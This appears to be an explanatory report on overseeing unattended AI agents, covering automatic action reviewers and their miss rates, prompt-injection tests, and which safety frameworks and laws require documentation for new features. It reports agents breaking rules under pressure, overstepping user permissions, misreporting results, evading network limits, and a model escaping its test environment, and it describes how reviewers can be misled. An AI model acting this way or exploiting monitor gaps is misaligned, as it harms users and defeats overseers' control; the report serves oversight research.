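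The percentages are weak evidence of how often agents break rules in everyday use, because every task in the experiment was designed to be impossible. Most scheduled tasks are possible, but one can become impossible after the user sets it up, for example if a folder fills up or a login expires. The experiment also used prompts to make agents persistent, while developers may do this through training, and it tested only one commercial model.

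Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, telling the agent to keep a file of what it was doing, why, and what each decision was based on. When three of the models ran alone and were pushed to finish, keeping the file lowered their violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4%. A questioning user lowered it to 25.0%. The effect of the notes varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Luna did as well with them as with a questioning user, while the smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, kept the notes in every episode and broke the rules exactly as often as before.

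### How often automatic review fails

Automatic review could take over more of the user's role, because it can block an action as well as prompt the agent to reconsider. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate model approves or refuses any action it tries to take outside.

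In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted a person each time. The automated reviewer refused only seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer method, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user. An overnight run with the same pattern would stall three times instead of 720, which makes unattended work far more practical.

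The reviewer approved about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, yet it caught most of the dangerous actions in OpenAI's tests. This is another reason not to judge oversight by its approval rate.

Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code sees the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. It doesn't see Claude's explanations or the material Claude has read, so neither can mislead it. The published miss rates for both companies' systems vary widely with the test:

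| Dangerous actions in the test | Reviewer | Tested by | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commands planted in the tester study | Claude Code | Anthropic | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped | Claude Code, earlier version | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Claude Code, earlier version | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Artificial cases of an agent overstepping | Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% |
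| Artificial prompt injections aimed at running code or extracting data | Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | 0.7% |

The 52 real cases are the closest to ordinary use, but with so few, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Scheduled tasks may make this mistake more likely because the user's only message may be a broad instruction from months ago, and nobody is there to clarify it.

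Automatic review does much worse when the request is unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, and its reviewer failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the agent's changes were edits to project files, which the reviewer didn't check. The test predates the version in Anthropic's tester study, but it still suggests that automatic review is poorly suited to vague scheduled tasks, even if the reviewer handles obvious dangers well.

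Outside groups have also tested the Claude Code system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic separately commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. The review accounts for little of this, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review, and 19.03% without that review or the sandbox. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attackers who adapt to the current ones may do better.

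Wrong refusals matter more when nobody is there to overrule them. An earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and Claude could usually try another way. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code turns to the user. If the run has no interface for asking questions, Claude Code shuts down instead. This leaves the work unfinished but avoids approval prompts that nobody would see.

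Neither company treats automatic review as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the Codex reviewer, which also can't see what happens inside the sandbox. Anthropic says its own system is not a "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of important infrastructure.

### What an unattended run loses

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes at least four ways developers oversee agents: they set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, monitor it in real time and review its work afterwards. Only the real-time monitoring stops entirely when the user leaves.

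Much is lost when no one is watching, if the alternative is an ideal supervisor who reads every step, knows the facts and can halt the run at once. That supervisor would catch the wrong delivery date, question an agent that was about to break a rule, and stop Yue's agent at the first deletion. But the evidence suggests that people rarely supervise like this for long, especially while doing other work.

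A more realistic supervisor clicks through prompts between other jobs. For dangerous commands like those in Anthropic's study, removing that person loses about 14% of the catches that an ideal supervisor would make, or less than 1% if there is good automatic review. On approval prompts, the evidence favours those who say that permissions and automatic checks matter more than having someone present.

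A user's presence seems to matter more for correcting an agent's course. Even inattentive users sometimes supply a missing fact, answer a question or notice that a run has plainly gone wrong. Anthropic's interruption data show that this happens regularly but not how much harm it prevents, so nobody can yet measure what is lost when no user is present. The loss is probably small for a daily weather summary and much larger for a job that depends on things only the user knows.

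The substitutes differ in how much evidence supports them. Limits that the software enforces don't need an experiment to show that they work when no one is watching, provided they cover every route to the harmful action. Automatic review has the best measurements, though most come from the companies that sell it and concern programming. One experiment with scripted users supports pausing the agent to ask for its reasons. Written notes helped some models but had no effect on one.

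Checking a plan before the first run also looks promising, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands. But they may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they are catching dangerous plans.

The evidence for reviewing the work afterwards is weaker. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, on checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first, one participant asked for a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. Another participant said it was hard to go back to a run they hadn't checked straight away, which anyone who wakes up to a finished task would have to do.

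The researchers then designed a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

That is a particular problem for digests and briefings. Automatic review checks actions, so it has little to block when an assistant leaves out the landlord's message or repeats a false claim, as the OpenClaw agents did after their heartbeats. The user reading the result in the morning may be the only check on such errors.

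## Which rules ask for safety documentation when a feature ships

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, but they may add a timer or an email trigger to an existing model with only a release note and a help page. Whether that is enough depends on when each rule requires a new document, which is usually when a developer releases a new model. Some rules also cover changes to an existing model, but only if the change is "significant" or "material", and the developer normally decides whether it is.

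### OpenAI's test for a changed deployment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too.

Before a release that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report explains the ways severe harm could happen, which safeguards address it and how well they work. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that makes recommendations to top management.

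The process applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release
- any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier"
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as "significant new features", that makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable"
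- minor updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable.

The clause on changed deployment comes closest to covering a new way of starting a run. It requires judging both whether the change is significant and whether the earlier reports are still valid, because a feature can matter to customers without invalidating those reports. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases.

The framework also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sending a supplier the wrong delivery date or emptying an inbox falls far below that threshold. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers lesser harms, but the framework doesn't require a report on them.

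Unattended running could still matter if a safeguard depends on a person. OpenAI lists arguments that a Safeguards Report might include about a model that pursues harmful aims of its own. One is that "AI and human oversight" will detect and stop the harm. If that oversight were supposed to come from the user, the argument wouldn't hold for runs with no user present. Another argument is that the model lacks the means to persist long enough to do damage. OpenAI would have reason to recheck that argument if a feature restarted the model every hour.

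OpenAI also studies *long-range autonomy*, a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It hasn't set a threshold for this, but a model that reaches High in one of the three main areas needs a report on safeguards against misalignment. Long-range autonomy is a property of the model, though, so adding a timer doesn't change it.

Even when a feature calls for a new report, the public may not see it. The Capabilities and Safeguards Reports are internal. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" without specifying what makes a deployment major, and it may redact or summarise what it releases.

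### OpenAI's 2026 revisions

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The month before, an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

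In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 update when citing the framework. A limited search found no later version, so the 2025 text was probably still in force in early December.

This matters for unattended runs because OpenAI's dots use Astra. OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An always-on agent with those abilities is easier to imagine causing severe harm than a reminder is. OpenAI launched dots in the same month as Astra, so its reports on the model may already cover always-on use.

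OpenAI then published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. Safety cases are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, common in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices. It wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. That would cover training a new model but not adding a feature to a finished one. OpenAI introduced dots and team tasks on 29 September.

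In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before moving to each new stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model that already runs in ChatGPT has passed the last of these reviews, and adding scheduled tasks doesn't move it to another stage.

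Yet one of OpenAI's reasons for strict controls during research would also apply to scheduled tasks. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI said many actions in training happen without a person looking at each one, so it set up constant monitoring and a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI also published response times from a real failure. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network limits and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Similar figures for failed scheduled tasks would help users decide how much to let an assistant do overnight.

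### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. These reports can take account of features released between models, which a document written only for a new model would miss. But the policy is about catastrophic risks, so Anthropic could follow it fully without reporting how often a Cowork task sends the wrong email.

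An earlier version also called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of getting more out of a model had accumulated, even if no single improvement was large. New triggers and permissions might not have counted, because the test was about capability.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also focuses on capability. Google DeepMind reassesses later versions of a released model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A Gmail monitor in Spark changes when the model starts work and what it reads, but not its abilities. Neither company's policy treats unattended running as a reason in itself for a new assessment.

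### Legal duties in California and Europe

Companies write these frameworks themselves and can revise them, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is binding. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the website TensorFeed. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

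SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but the phrase refers to the model, and a developer can add a timer or a new connection to Gmail without changing the model.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", commits a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as theft, if a person did it. But the definition applies only when a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than an overnight task that takes $500 from one user.

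California also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI uses a newer document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, to meet this requirement. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But the clause on significant new features is in the Preparedness Framework, so ignoring that clause might not violate California's requirement that developers follow their published framework.

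In the European Union, the AI Act binds providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. The code's safety chapter requires companies to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The code's examples of such grounds include material changes in how people use the model or how it is integrated into other systems.

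These examples suit features better than SB 53's wording does, because a model's uses and connections can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's version, in its Frontier Governance Framework, is that it may update a report if the model's use or integrations "materially increase risk". A scheduled task with access to email is clearly an integration, but it is harder to show that the task materially increases a risk of the kind the code covers.

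OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one. A model could gain email triggers, a browser with saved logins and a wallet between two checks and still be exempt. OpenAI would still have a duty to update the report if the case for accepting the risks no longer held, but someone at the company would have to conclude that the duty applied.

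Under the framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for the duties under SB 53 in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for those under the code in Europe. Users learn less from the European reports than from a system card, because the full reports go to regulators and the code requires only a public summary, and only where one is necessary.

Data protection law applies to smaller harms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to assess data processing before it begins if it is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and to review the assessment when the risk changes. A feature that starts reading inboxes overnight could require an assessment even if it uses an existing model. But the organisation doesn't have to publish the assessment, so users may never learn the findings.

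### Event-triggered tasks, clause by clause

Applying each clause to the event triggers that OpenAI added to ChatGPT Work in August 2026 gives these results:

| Clause | Does it call for a new document? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework: a new frontier model | No. The feature used existing models. | The text |
| Preparedness Framework: an agentic system that substantially extends the capability frontier | Probably not. The agent starts sooner but can't do harder work. | OpenAI's judgement, though the answer is fairly clear |
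| Preparedness Framework: a significant change in deployment | Possibly, if the earlier reports no longer apply. | OpenAI's judgement |
| Preparedness Framework: an update with unexpected gains in capability | No. The feature didn't require an updated model. | The text |
| Frontier Governance Framework: use or integrations that materially increase risk | Possibly, if the added risk is severe enough. | OpenAI's judgement |
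| Frontier Governance Framework: the six-month check | Only if capabilities have materially changed, unless another exemption applies. | OpenAI's judgement |
| SB 53: a new or substantially modified model | Almost certainly not. The trigger is outside the model. | Mostly the text |

OpenAI has a good argument that its Capabilities Report still applied. The company aims to test models at their strongest settings, with the best available supporting software and almost no refusals, so a dangerous ability should show up in those tests whether or not ChatGPT offers event triggers. Programmers could also already connect OpenAI's models to their own timers and inboxes, so the feature added little for a skilled attacker.

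It is less clear whether the rules call for a Safeguards Report. One argument OpenAI allows in such a report is "Trust-based Access", meaning that the people who can use a model won't use it to cause severe harm. An event trigger lets someone outside that group send text to the model and choose when the model reads it. If OpenAI's safeguards depended on vetting customers, it should have considered whether a stranger could reach the model through a customer's account.

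The other safeguards probably remained more effective, since refusals and automatic monitoring don't need a user at the screen. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to computing costs. It has covered all of Astra's tool use since 7 August. An alert after half an hour could stop a long attack but might come too late for a task that finishes in five minutes.

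The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold for harm of 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident. If an attacker sent the same prompt injection to a million people whose tasks respond to new email, the losses would reach $1 billion only if they averaged $1,000 per person, and OpenAI would have to count them as one incident. That is unlikely while payments need approval, but an assessment should consider such scenarios. The total loss depends on how many people use the feature, so tests of a single agent would miss it.

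A careful reader could therefore conclude that no clause clearly required a new document for event-triggered tasks. OpenAI may have reached the same conclusion, but an outsider can't tell from the help page whether it did a thorough review first.

### What developers publish about their agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, shows that developers rarely document an agent separately from its model. The researchers recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and business tools. They used public sources and correspondence with developers, and didn't test the agents.

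Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Some developers may have run tests and kept the results private.

The index covers products available by the end of 2025, so it doesn't include Claude Cowork, Gemini Spark or ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks. It counts whole agents rather than individual features, so ChatGPT agent gets credit for a system card that doesn't mention scheduled runs. A count by feature would probably show bigger gaps, since companies have less reason to write a separate document for a feature than for a product.

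### Whether a help page is enough

A help page can be a sensible way to document a minor feature on a tested model. Users can read it while they are choosing settings, and it can include which setting stops a task from sending email. A system card full of test scores is less useful then. Developers can also correct a help page the same day they learn of a problem.

Full assessments would also take a lot of work because these products change so often. Between 17 June and 2 December 2026, OpenAI announced changes to scheduled tasks, ChatGPT Work or dots on at least seven dates, about once every four weeks. If each change needed its own system card, OpenAI would have to release features more slowly or write cards that mostly repeated one another. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those already in place, which is reasonable for something like a new page in the sidebar.

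The objection is that small changes add up. ChatGPT went from reminders in January 2025 to email-triggered tasks in late 2026 through steps that were each smaller than the total change.

A rule can miss risk that builds up over several small changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer reassesses a product only when a change raises its risk by more than 25%, and each of seven changes raises it by 15%. If the developer compares each version with the one just before it, no change triggers a review, even though the risk ends up at about 2.7 times its starting level (1.15^7). If the developer instead compares each version with the last one it assessed, the second change triggers a review, because the risk has by then risen about 32% (1.15^2 ≈ 1.32).

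OpenAI's clause on changed deployment allows the better comparison because it depends on whether the existing reports still apply, not on how large the latest change is. But someone has to make that comparison, and the clause sets no date for it.

Changes can also be riskier in combination, because a prompt injection can only cause harm if a task can both read a stranger's text and do something harmful with it. Even if each feature's help page is accurate, there may be no page that describes what happens when a user turns on both.

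The case for relying on a help page is strong for the January 2025 reminders but weak for event triggers, which OpenAI's help page explains without mentioning prompt injection. Even for event triggers, a full system card would be excessive if the model hadn't changed.

It would be more proportionate to add to an existing card, as OpenAI did with prompt-injection results in the GPT-5.6 card. For event triggers, the addition could report how often an attack succeeds when the hostile email itself starts the run, how that rate changes after repeated attempts, and whether the task reliably stops when nobody answers an approval prompt.
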